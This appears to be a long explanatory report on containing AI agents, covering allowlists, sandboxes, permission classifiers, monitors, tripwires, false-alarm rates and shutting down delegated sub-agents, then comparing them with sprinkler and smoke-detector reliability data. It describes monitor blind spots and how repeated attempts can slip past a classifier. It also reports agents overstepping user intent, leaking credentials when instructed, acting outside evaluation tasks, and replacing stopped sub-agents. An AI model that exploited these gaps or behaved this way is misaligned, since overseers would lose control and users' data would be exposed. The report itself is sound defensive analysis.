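Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants every function the approved destination offers. This makes a list of domains much more permissive than it looks. A code-hosting site, for example, lets an agent download a library, but it may also let any account holder publish files. By this reasoning, Davidovich and colleagues' list of 205 domains grants every function of those sites, and few companies could list them all.

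The session-token rule that Anthropic added afterwards limits what an agent can do at a destination as well as which destinations it can reach. A second proxy inside the virtual machine enforces the rule, because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. A company can do the same for its own services, but this is harder for an outside site whose uploads and downloads look alike to a proxy.

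Anthropic also advises being wary of custom components. Across its products, the hypervisors, gVisor and the system-call filters held, while its custom-built proxy failed. The advice is sensible because standard components have faced attackers for much longer. But the proxy's failure is weak evidence for it, since a long-tested proxy with the same list of domains would also have let the files out.

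Three reports about Claude Code, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, support the advice better. The program is supposed to ask whether the user trusts a folder before it acts on anything inside. Anthropic's startup code processed some of the folder's contents before asking, so the limit was sound but took effect too late. The company now waits for the user to agree before processing them.

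### What the limits cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much restrictions reduce an agent's success. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 programming and system tasks, three times each, under three sets of rules. The first set gave agents full administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and a writable file system. The second removed only the administrator rights. The third and strictest set added the 205-domain allowlist, made the file system read-only outside a few working folders, and blocked every way of regaining privileges.

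Under the strictest rules, every combination solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade.

On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%. The allowlist, the read-only files and the remaining restrictions lowered it by only another 1.8 points. This split may depend on the order in which the restrictions were added, but it suggests that a broad allowlist need not reduce success much.

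The agents learned of the rules only when an action failed. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied closely, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code when the agent couldn't install it normally. On one of these tasks, the success rate stayed at 84% while the typical cost nearly tripled. Operators might avoid some of this expense by telling the agent about the limits or installing the necessary tools beforehand.

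The study did not measure how much the restrictions improved security. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this as well in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They planted misleading instructions and malicious resources in coding tasks, then ran six coding agents, all using GLM-5.2, with individual restrictions switched on and off. The table gives the change, in percentage points, when a restriction was on.

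| Restriction | Attack checks that succeeded | Task checks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |
| Limits on file paths | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| List of permitted commands | −48.1 | −1.5 |

Network isolation reduced the rate of successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%. It reduced the agents' performance almost entirely on the parts of tasks that required a network, and their work on local code was unaffected. Limits on file paths didn't reduce performance because the legitimate work took place inside the permitted folders and the attacks were aimed outside them. Each restriction was tested on its own two to four tasks, so the results can't be used to rank the restrictions in general. They do indicate that a limit interferes little with legitimate work when the harmful action needs something that the task does not.

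A limit also works only if it is switched on, and coding agents often leave that to the user. Zhu and colleagues studied ten mechanisms across 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 cases in which an agent had one of them. In 109 of those cases, the user had to enable the mechanism. Not all of these are missing protections, because the ten mechanisms include automatic approval, which weakens security. But read-only mode was optional in 30 of the 31 agents that had it.

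Passive limits cannot prevent a harm that needs the same access as the task. The coding agent has to edit the checkout code, so it can also break it or introduce a security flaw. Anthropic accepts that a compromised agent in Cowork could damage everything in the folder the user has shared. An operator can narrow the access, for example by giving the agent a copy of the code and read-only use of the database. This keeps a bad edit away from customers until someone merges it into the live version, but a person or a program still has to examine the edit to find out whether it is bad.

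## Interventions that wait for detection

When a harmful action needs the same access as the task, the operator has to rely on active containment. Someone or something must observe the action, judge that it is harmful, and respond before the damage is done. The chance of stopping it is therefore a product of three probabilities:

*P*(stopped) = *P*(observed) × *P*(judged harmful, if observed) × *P*(stopped in time, if judged harmful)

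Suppose monitoring software records 95% of harmful actions, a classifier recognises 85% of those, and the response comes in time for 95% of the ones it recognises. The system then stops about 77% of harmful actions (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95), and nearly a quarter succeed. Even a perfect classifier would raise the share stopped only to about 90%, because some actions would still go unrecorded and some responses would come too late.

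Published detection rates usually measure only how well a monitor judges the actions it reviews. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, but it doesn't review edits inside the project folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that programmers can review those edits later in the project's version history. If the agent introduces a security flaw while repairing a checkout page in that folder, the classifier cannot catch it.

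Whether a monitor can intervene in time depends mostly on whether the agent has to wait for its judgement before acting. Auto mode checks each action before it runs, so it can stop any action it recognises as harmful. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reviews their work afterwards, according to IT Brief Australia, so it can prevent only later harm.

### What can notice a problem

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published that August, gives a figure of 97%. Neither figure measures how often users would stop a harmful request.

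Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and missed only six of those that testers refused. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, a small improvement over the classifier alone given how much the requests interrupt users.

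The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a programmer working on a live database might be more careful. But evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

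The classifier works in two stages. A fast check makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a slower check that reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and malicious instructions on a web page do not reach the classifier. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

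The 83% catch rate comes from a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic took the actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out misbehaviour that nobody noticed. In later tests on synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research wrote for Anthropic, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. But real overreach can be harder to recognise than an attack, because it looks like ordinary problem-solving taken too far.

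In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the 52-action test, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the version history.

In Anthropic's staff exercise, where Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs, the user had given the harmful instruction, so nothing looked anomalous. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. In such a case, the operator can record every action and still stop almost none. By August 2026, auto mode had a rule never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user wants it. This should help if the classifier recognises the transfer, but an earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

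A tripwire raises an alarm when an agent touches something that no legitimate task needs, such as a fake password. After the staff exercise, Anthropic employees discussed the working prompt in an internal chat, and one pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The employees added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A well-placed tripwire seldom gives a false alarm, but it misses any agent that does damage elsewhere.

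Anomaly alerts compare an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose recording which tools an agent uses, and in what order, for each goal it pursues. The system raises an alert if this pattern changes while the goal stays the same, for example if a trading agent starts taking unusually large positions when its goal is still to optimise a portfolio. They report that their full system, which also checks permissions and sequences of actions, detected 99.8% of violations. However, language models wrote the test cases and judged the results, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the system would work on real agents.

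*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Permissions that nobody wrote down

A classifier can also fail because it lacks information about what the user permits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission checkers of three coding agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved most of the actions that exceeded the task's permitted scope (54% in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex). They also blocked some permitted actions, and the rates at which they blocked permitted and out-of-scope actions did not differ statistically significantly.

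In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets but did not say whose files it could delete. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool outputs.

Using a stronger model as the checker did not help. Misses rose slightly in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to judge the actions that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

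Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request that named, for example, the environment, the owner and the software component the agent could touch. Miss rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the three agents repeated the 128 operations tasks with these statements, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. The statements came from the same answer key that defined the errors, so ordinary users would probably write less precise ones and get a smaller improvement.

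These results also strengthen the case for passive limits. Once someone has written down that the agent may delete only one user's files in the test environment, the operator can often enforce that rule with a credential that has no other permissions, instead of relying on a classifier to infer which deletions are allowed.

### Thousands of false alarms

Even an accurate classifier can overwhelm the people who respond to it. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The classifier catches 83% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It then raises

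10 × 0.83 ≈ 8 true alarms

999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 600 is real. At two minutes per alarm, the company would need about 167 hours of review a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The 0.5% false-alarm rate is an assumption, but it is close to the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents.

Axelsson made the same argument about systems that detect network intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance. A better detection rate would hardly help the company, because catching all 10 harmful actions would add only two true alarms to the 5,000 false ones. Half of the alarms would be real only if the classifier flagged about eight harmless actions in a million, instead of 5,000.

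Reducing false alarms usually means missing more harmful actions. In Anthropic's test, the fast first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 harmful ones. Adding the slower second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed to 17%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so the mistake causes one retry. If there were 5,000 false alarms among a million actions, a company would hardly notice the retries, but it could not tolerate a shutdown for each one. If each alarm called an engineer instead, the engineers would soon stop taking the calls seriously.

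OpenAI's experience suggests that a monitor can produce far fewer alerts. IT Brief Australia reports that in five months the company's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests. That is around seven a day, few enough for a small team to investigate. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and the employees missed.

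### From one blocked action to a full stop

The mildest response is to block one action and let the agent continue. Auto mode does this and tells the agent to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Such a cut-off is necessary because an agent that can keep trying may eventually get a harmful action through. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three would pass would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Similar attempts probably fail or succeed together, so the real figure may be lower. In long sessions, however, the limit of 20 can cut off a harmless agent, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% it would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions.

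Wang and colleagues describe four stronger responses that stop short of shutdown. An operator can monitor the agent more closely and require human approval for risky decisions. The operator can also let it finish its current task but not plan another, or replace some of its tools with read-only versions. The strongest response is to move the agent into an isolated environment where its tools return realistic results but have no outside effect, so people can watch what it would have done.

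One reason for these intermediate steps is that an abrupt stop can itself cause harm. A trading agent may buy one asset and then sell another to offset the risk. If the operator shuts it down between the two trades, the firm is left with the risk. A coding agent that stops halfway through restructuring a shop's database could leave the shop unable to take orders.

Revoking a credential cuts off an agent's access to a service even if its program keeps running. This works best when each agent has its own credential, as in Cowork. If ten agents and the company's website share one access token, revoking it to stop one misbehaving agent also cuts off the other nine and the website.

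Sometimes the operator has to stop every copy of an agent. The copies run on the same model and often read the same material, so a document that misled one may have misled others. A false alarm is most disruptive when it stops every copy, so the operator should decide beforehand who can order a full stop and on what evidence. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. An organisation can also suspend a whole activity. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents had acted outside their task, and added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

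### Agents that have delegated their work

Stopping an agent is harder once it has passed work to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that produces a financial report by coordinating three others, which collect company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trends. The coding agent might similarly start one sub-agent to search the error logs and another, on a rented server, to run the tests. Ending the coding agent's process doesn't necessarily end theirs, because a program can keep running after the one that started it has stopped. The sub-agents may still hold working credentials and be able to start more agents.

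The operator needs to record which agent started which, where each one runs and what access it received. This has to happen at the time of delegation, because the information may be impossible to reconstruct in an emergency. Wang and colleagues' system logs every new sub-agent and can extend a restriction from a parent to all its descendants. Otherwise, an agent that had lost access to a tool could ask a sub-agent to use it.

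It is safer for the operator to block the creation of new agents first, then revoke the credentials, and only then end the processes. If the operator ends the sub-agents first, the coordinating agent may treat their disappearance as a fault and replace them. A virtual machine simplifies the last step because shutting it down ends everything running inside, but this does not stop jobs that the agent has started elsewhere.

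Delegation also makes harmful actions harder to recognise. A sub-agent receives the coordinating agent's instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so a task the user never wanted looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the coordinating agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's own words. When the sub-agent finishes, auto mode checks its actions in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. If this second check finds a problem, auto mode still passes on the results, but with a warning attached.

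Within one company, an operator can at least require every agent to use the same logging system. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be no single operator with the whole record or the authority to stop them all. Tomašev and colleagues warn that accountability is difficult to trace in large networks of agents, and that central oversight may not be possible.

Even a complete stop may leave the cause of the problem in place. Many agents save notes, instructions or reusable procedures for later sessions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) points out that this saved material can bring harmful behaviour back, so blocking a harmful event does not show that anyone has repaired its cause. The problem may return if an operator restarts the agent with its old memory.

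### Can any program recognise every harm?

Active containment depends on a judgement that has a theoretical limit as well as practical ones. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt.

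The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a perfect harm checker exists. Given any program and input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether the program will cause harm.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, in isolation from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. If *T* halts, the new program goes on to the harmful step. If *T* runs forever, it never gets there. The new program is therefore harmful exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
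4. The harm checker's answer about the new program would then reveal whether *T* halts. This would work for every *T* and *I*, which Turing showed to be impossible, so the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

The proof rules out less than the paper's title suggests. A checker could still classify many programs correctly and block any that it cannot classify, though this would block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. They also argue that checking only restricted kinds of program would be useless for a superintelligence, which would have to deal with problems as complex as the world itself.

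That may be true of a superintelligence, but it matters little for the monitors companies use today. A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions can improve a great deal before undecidability limits it. Its task is also easier than the harm checker's, because it usually judges one proposed action rather than everything the agent might ever do. Undecidability becomes relevant again when the proposed action is to run a long program the agent has just written.

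Fixed limits do not require the judgement that the proof shows to be impossible. No algorithm can predict for every program whether it will ever try to open a network connection, but a firewall can refuse the attempt when it happens. The proof itself depends on a fixed limit, since it assumes that *T* can't harm anyone while it runs in isolation.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss complete isolation only as an extreme that would give up the benefits of a superintelligence. The objection is reasonable for a sealed box, but an agent limited by an allowlist or a rate cap can still do much of its work. Such limits don't meet their definition of containment, because they block some harmless actions and permit some harmful ones. Under a cap of 100 emails an hour, for example, any of the 100 could be harmful. But the cap holds for every program the agent might run, as long as the software that enforces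 it works correctly. Engineers can try to prove that this software does, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs.

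## How reliable sprinklers and detectors are

Companies have used AI monitors for only a few years, so nobody has a long record of how often they work when needed. Sprinklers are an active measure with a much longer history. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes US fire standards, has published figures on them since 1897, according to *A review of sprinkler system effectiveness studies* (Frank, Gravestock and colleagues, 2013). In 1912, after the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire, a New York State commission heard estimates that sprinklers succeeded 75% to 95% of the time. A century later, the studies that Frank and colleagues collected gave an even wider range, from 70.1% to 99.5%. Much of the variation comes from which fires researchers counted and what they called a success.

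### Four measures

Fire engineers use four measures for a system such as a sprinkler:

- Reliability is the probability that it will open and supply water when there is a fire.
- Efficacy is the probability that it will then affect the fire as its designers intended, which usually means stopping it from growing.
- Effectiveness is the probability that both happen, so it equals reliability multiplied by efficacy.
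- Availability is the probability that the system is not out of service for inspection, testing or maintenance. Frank and colleagues count it as part of reliability.

Some researchers estimate availability separately. Watanabe studied the maintenance records of 97 Japanese sprinkler systems in 1979 and estimated a reliability of 98.9%, an efficacy of 99.9% and an availability of 99.3%. Multiplying the three gives an effectiveness of about 98%.

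Even a perfectly effective sprinkler does not prevent all loss, because it opens only after a fire reaches a certain size. In the NFPA's data for 2015–2019, 76% of fire deaths in buildings with sprinklers occurred in fires that never spread beyond the room or object where they began. Some of the victims were at the spot where the fire started, or could not escape without help.

### Fault trees and fire records

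Engineers can estimate a system's reliability from how often each valve, pump and pipe fails. They combine these figures in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would stop the whole system. If the system needs every part, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Milke (2013), in *Performance and Reliability of Fire Protection Systems*, gives the example of five parts that are each 95% reliable but together are only 77% reliable (0.95⁵). If a part has a backup, both have to fail, so two pumps that each fail 5% of the time would fail together only 0.25% of the time.

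This arithmetic assumes that the parts fail independently. Frank and colleagues warn that a poorly maintained building may have several faulty parts at once, in which case the second pump adds much less than calculated.

The other method is to count how often systems worked or failed in real fires. This gives a better average because it includes every cause of failure, even those engineers didn't think of. But fire reports rarely record a system's design standard or maintenance history, so engineers cannot use them to work out how much a second water tank would help. Frank and colleagues recommend starting with the average from fire records and then estimating how many of the recorded failures a second tank would have prevented.

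### The American record

The newest NFPA figures cover 2017–2021. Bieber summarises them in *NFPA sprinkler statistics* for VdS, a German company that inspects fire protection systems. Sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to open them. They were effective in 97% of the fires in which they operated, and therefore in 89% of all fires large enough to open them.

These figures change little between editions. *US Experience with Sprinklers* (Ahrens, 2022) gives 92% and 96% for 2015–2019, or 88% overall. NFPA (2017) gives the same 92% and 96% for 2010–2014.

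Only one sprinkler opened in 77% of the fires in which any did, according to Ahrens. In the newer data, the system was effective in 99% of fires that opened one sprinkler but only 82% of those that opened eleven or more. The rate was probably lower because more sprinklers open when a fire is already spreading, not because the extra sprinklers made the system less effective.

Dry-pipe sprinkler systems failed to operate in 14% of fires, compared with 7% for wet-pipe systems, whose pipes are always full of water. The pipes in a dry-pipe system, which suits unheated buildings, hold air until a sprinkler opens and a valve lets the water in.

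The data come from fire departments, most of which take part in a voluntary national reporting system. Firefighters, few of whom are sprinkler specialists, fill in the reports. The data don't include unreported fires.

Comparisons of deaths and losses need more caution than the operating figures. In 2015–2019, the death rate per fire was 89% lower in buildings with sprinklers than in buildings with no automatic extinguishing system, but the two groups of buildings also differ in other ways. Milke's figures for warehouses in 2005–2009 show a higher death rate with wet-pipe sprinklers (2.0 deaths per 1,000 fires) than with no sprinklers (1.2), though sprinklers are unlikely to have made warehouses deadlier. Thomas found that average losses in storage buildings were about two and a half times higher where there were sprinklers. Thomas suggested that these buildings may be larger and hold more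 valuable goods, but could not confirm this from the data.

### How the same fires give different results

How reliable sprinklers appear can depend greatly on which fires are counted. Suppose that 100 fires start in buildings with sprinklers. Fifteen are too small to open a sprinkler, and ten start in rooms without sprinklers. Sprinklers open in 69 of the other 75 and control 66 of those fires.

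| Fires counted | Controlled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in which a sprinkler opened | 66 of 69 | 96% |
| Those in which a sprinkler should have opened | 66 of 75 | 88% |
| All fires in buildings with sprinklers | 66 of 100 | 66% |

Marryatt's study of Australia and New Zealand, at the top of Frank and colleagues' range with 99.5%, left out fires in which no sprinkler opened, even if one should have. Juneja's study of Ontario, at the bottom with 70.1%, counted every fire in a building with sprinklers and treated fires that were too small to open a sprinkler, or in another part of the building, as failures. Frank and colleagues consider this too harsh. The NFPA uses the middle method, which is the most useful for someone deciding whether to rely on a sprinkler.

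Marryatt's figure reflects the systems studied as well as the method of counting. Koffel notes in *Reliability of Automatic Sprinkler Systems* that those systems had unusually good inspection and maintenance, and higher water pressure.

The *Optimal Sprinkler Report* (2019) covers 879 British fires for which there is a recorded reason why the sprinklers did not operate. Of these, 370 were in areas without sprinklers and 115 were too small to set them off. Only 57 were fires in which the system should have worked but did not. The report infers from 57 out of 879 that sprinklers are 94% reliable, but the sprinklers did not operate in any of the 879 fires. A failure rate would have to compare the 57 failures with the fires in which sprinklers did open.

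Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Marryatt called a result satisfactory if the damage stayed within 20% of the value of the building and its contents. British guidance from 2003 recommends a stricter test, that no more than four sprinklers open. The NFPA judged sprinklers satisfactory in 96% of fires between 1925 and 1964, but four or fewer opened in only 71%. A test based on the number of sprinklers would reach 96% only if it allowed as many as 36 to 40 to open.

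Frank and colleagues conclude that sprinklers in general are most likely between 90% and 95% effective. The recent American figures are slightly below this range, as is an 86% estimate from New Zealand fire reports for 2001–2010, though many of those reports were ambiguous.

### Koffel's one in six

Koffel argued that the commonly quoted 96% reliability of sprinklers was too high. In NFPA data for 1989–1998, sprinklers operated in about 84% of an estimated 273,400 fires. The rate ranged from 74% in places of public assembly to 91% in factories. These rates measure only whether the sprinklers operated, so their effectiveness would have been lower.

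The Alliance for Fire Safety commissioned the paper, but the count comes from the NFPA, so the sponsorship matters mainly when judging the interpretation. Koffel is open about the weak points. The data left out fires that were too small, but could not show whether the part of the building where the fire began had sprinklers. Some of the apparent failures were therefore fires that no sprinkler could have reached.

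Unreported fires are another difficulty, because an owner may never call the fire department about a small fire that a sprinkler put out. Koffel calculated that if a third of fires went unreported and sprinklers worked in all of them, the failure rate would fall from one in six to one in nine. It would fall to one in ten if he also excluded failures in fires that began in areas without sprinklers, which he assumed were 8% of failures. He doubted the adjustment for unreported fires, since many American sprinkler systems automatically alert an outside monitoring service when water flows. Melinek's estimate for Britain gives that adjustment some support, as it suggests that fire services attended only 55% of the fires expected in industrial buildings with sprinklers. However, the estimate depends on an assumption about how the number of fires rises with floor area.

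The national reporting system later changed its categories for sprinkler performance to improve such estimates. NFPA's *U.S. Experience With Sprinklers*, which covers 2005–2009, leaves out buildings that had no sprinklers in the area of the fire. It gives a failure rate of 9%, compared with 16% in Koffel's data. The 84% is therefore probably too low as a measure of how often sprinklers work where they are present, but Koffel was right that 96% was too high.

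### Why sprinklers fail

The NFPA's figures for 2017–2021, as Bieber reports them, separate sprinklers that did not operate from those that operated but were ineffective.

| Cause | Did not operate | Operated but ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had turned the system off | 61% | – |
| Someone intervened by hand | 15% | 2% |
| Damaged parts | 9% | 6% |
| Lack of maintenance | 9% | 4% |
| Wrong type of system for the fire | 6% | 10% |
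| Water did not reach the fire | – | 48% |
| Not enough water | – | 30% |

Turning the system off is also the most common cause of failures to operate in other studies. It accounted for between 33% and 100% of these failures in the studies that Frank and colleagues reviewed. The extremes partly reflect small samples, since one study had only six failures.

Most component models cover only equipment failures, so they leave out valves that someone closed by mistake. Moelling and colleagues' 1980 study of four nuclear plants included them. The estimated reliability depended most on how likely such a mistake was and how often somebody inspected the system.

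In the American figures, sprinklers failed to operate in 8% of fires. The three causes other than shut-off and manual intervention made up 24% of these failures, or about 2% of fires. Without human interference, reliability would therefore be around 98%, close to Watanabe's estimate from maintenance records. The component models, which omit human interference, may thus be roughly right about the equipment but overstate how often a building has a working sprinkler.

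The New Zealand Fire Service Commission's *Effectiveness of Fire Safety Systems for Use in Quantitative Risk Assessments* (2008) estimates that typical sprinkler systems are out of service for testing, repairs and building work only 0.1% to 0.2% of the time. Yet in about 5% of fires in the American data (61% of 8%), the system failed because someone had turned it off. The two countries may differ, and some owners may forget to turn the water back on. Fires may also be more likely while the system is off, for example because workers are welding. In that case, the share of time a system is off would understate the danger.

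Sprinklers that operate but don't control the fire fail for different reasons. A new shelf or partition may block the water from reaching the fire. The water supply may be too weak for what is now in the room, as when a hotel stores foam mattresses in a room that used to hold chairs. The sprinklers in such a room can still pass every test of their valves and pumps, so Bieber recommends that inspectors also check whether the room's use has changed.

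Home smoke alarms are even easier to disable. An alarm near a kitchen may sound whenever someone burns toast, and an annoyed householder can take out the battery to stop it. False alarms can therefore reduce reliability even when the alarm works perfectly. Suppose a new model responds to 99% of fires, compared with 95% for an older one, but its extra false alarms lead one household in ten to disable it. It would then give a warning in only 89% of fires (0.9 × 0.99), fewer than the older model would if everyone left it switched on.

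Data on how people respond to working alarms cannot measure this effect, because they exclude detectors that someone had disabled. Milke reports that in commercial building fires where smoke detectors were operational, occupants responded to the alarm in 36% of cases and failed to respond in only 2%. The response was unknown in almost half.

### Failures that stay hidden until a test

A sprinkler system sits idle almost all the time, so a broken pump may go unnoticed until the next test or fire. The system's reliability therefore depends on how often someone tests it as well as on how often it breaks.

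Suppose that a pump breaks at random, at a constant rate of λ times a year, and that every test finds and repairs the fault. The probability that it has broken by time *t* after a test is

1 − e^(−λ*t*) ≈ λ*t*

where the approximation holds if λ*t* is small. This probability is zero just after a test and rises steadily to about λ*T* just before the next one, where *T* is the time between tests. A fire is equally likely to start at any moment in between, so the probability that it finds the pump broken is the average over the whole interval:

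(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

Milke gives figures for electric fire pumps, which raise the water pressure for the sprinklers and fail about 0.64 times a year. With monthly tests, *T* is 1/12 of a year:

0.64 × (1/12) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.7%, so the pump is 97.3% reliable

With weekly tests, *T* is 1/52 of a year:

0.64 × (1/52) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.6%, so the pump is 99.4% reliable

Both results match Milke's. For diesel pumps, which fail 1.02 times a year, the formula comes within 0.3 percentage points of his figures of 96.0% and 99.1%.

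So the same pump can fail in one fire in 37 or one in 160, depending only on how often it is tested. The approximation is too high when tests are rare. With one test a year, it gives a 32% chance that the electric pump is broken, while the exact average is 26%.

More frequent testing takes staff time, so it makes sense to require it where a failure would be hardest to make up for. A 2014 proposal for the NFPA's testing standard allowed monthly tests for many electric pumps but kept weekly tests for pumps in high-rise buildings beyond the reach of the fire department's own pumps.

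The formula also applies to a valve that someone closes and forgets to reopen. If this happens once every ten years and an inspector checks the valve once a year, the probability that it is closed when a fire starts is 5%. Weekly inspection reduces that to about 0.1%. An electrical sensor that immediately reports a closed valve reduces *T* to almost zero. Bieber describes such monitoring as standard in systems that follow VdS rules but at most optional under some other rules.

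A test helps only if it can reveal the fault and someone then repairs it. The New Zealand Fire Service Commission estimates that poor testing and maintenance would reduce the mechanical reliability of a typical sprinkler system with a diesel pump and a tank from 99% to 83%.

### Detectors and electronic sprinklers

Detection systems have more electronics than ordinary sprinklers. A New Zealand Fire Service Commission study estimates that alarm systems are 88% to 98% reliable, with the simpler ones at the top of the range. Even a working detector may respond too late, depending on the type of fire. Taking both factors into account, the study estimates that photoelectric smoke detection, which senses smoke with light, is 96% effective for a simple system in an office and 78% effective for a complex one in an apartment building. These estimates come from fault trees, and the study recommends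 them only as a first approximation.

The insurer FM Global has examined what happens when a sprinkler depends on such electronics. In a tall warehouse, an ordinary sprinkler can take too long to open. FM Global therefore designed a prototype called SMART for rolls of paper in stacks more than 42 feet (about 13 metres) high. Each sprinkler has a smoke detector and a temperature sensor. A central controller uses their signals to locate the fire, then opens electric valves to release water over it. The system is meant to release water within a few seconds of detection.

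*Evaluation of the Availability of the SMART Sprinkler System* (Chatterjee, 2016) compares this design with an ordinary wet-pipe system by modeling how their parts fail and how often engineers inspect them. In the model, ordinary sprinklers keep their usual inspection schedule. Chatterjee uses "availability" more broadly than Frank and colleagues do, to mean the probability that the system operates properly when needed.

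| System | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wet-pipe | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SMART, wired, yearly inspection | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| SMART, wired, twice-yearly inspection | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| SMART, wireless, yearly inspection | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| SMART, wireless, twice-yearly inspection | 0.94 | 0.89 |

SMART does worse because it needs everything an ordinary system needs, plus the sensors, the controller and the electric valves. The smoke detector contributes most to the difference. Chatterjee assumes it lasts 12 years on average before failing, compared with 192 years for the spray nozzle. By the λ*T*/2 formula, a detector with that failure rate and a yearly inspection would be broken about 4% of the time. This is a rough check, since Chatterjee's model also includes ageing. Inspecting SMART twice a year closes roughly half the gap with the ordinary system, much as the formula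 would predict.

The valve opens only if both sensors pass their thresholds. This presumably prevents some false alarms, but a failure in either sensor can keep the water off. The controller can report a detector that has stopped sending signals, but it cannot recognise one whose signals are slightly wrong, which could make the system miss a fire or release water when there is no fire.

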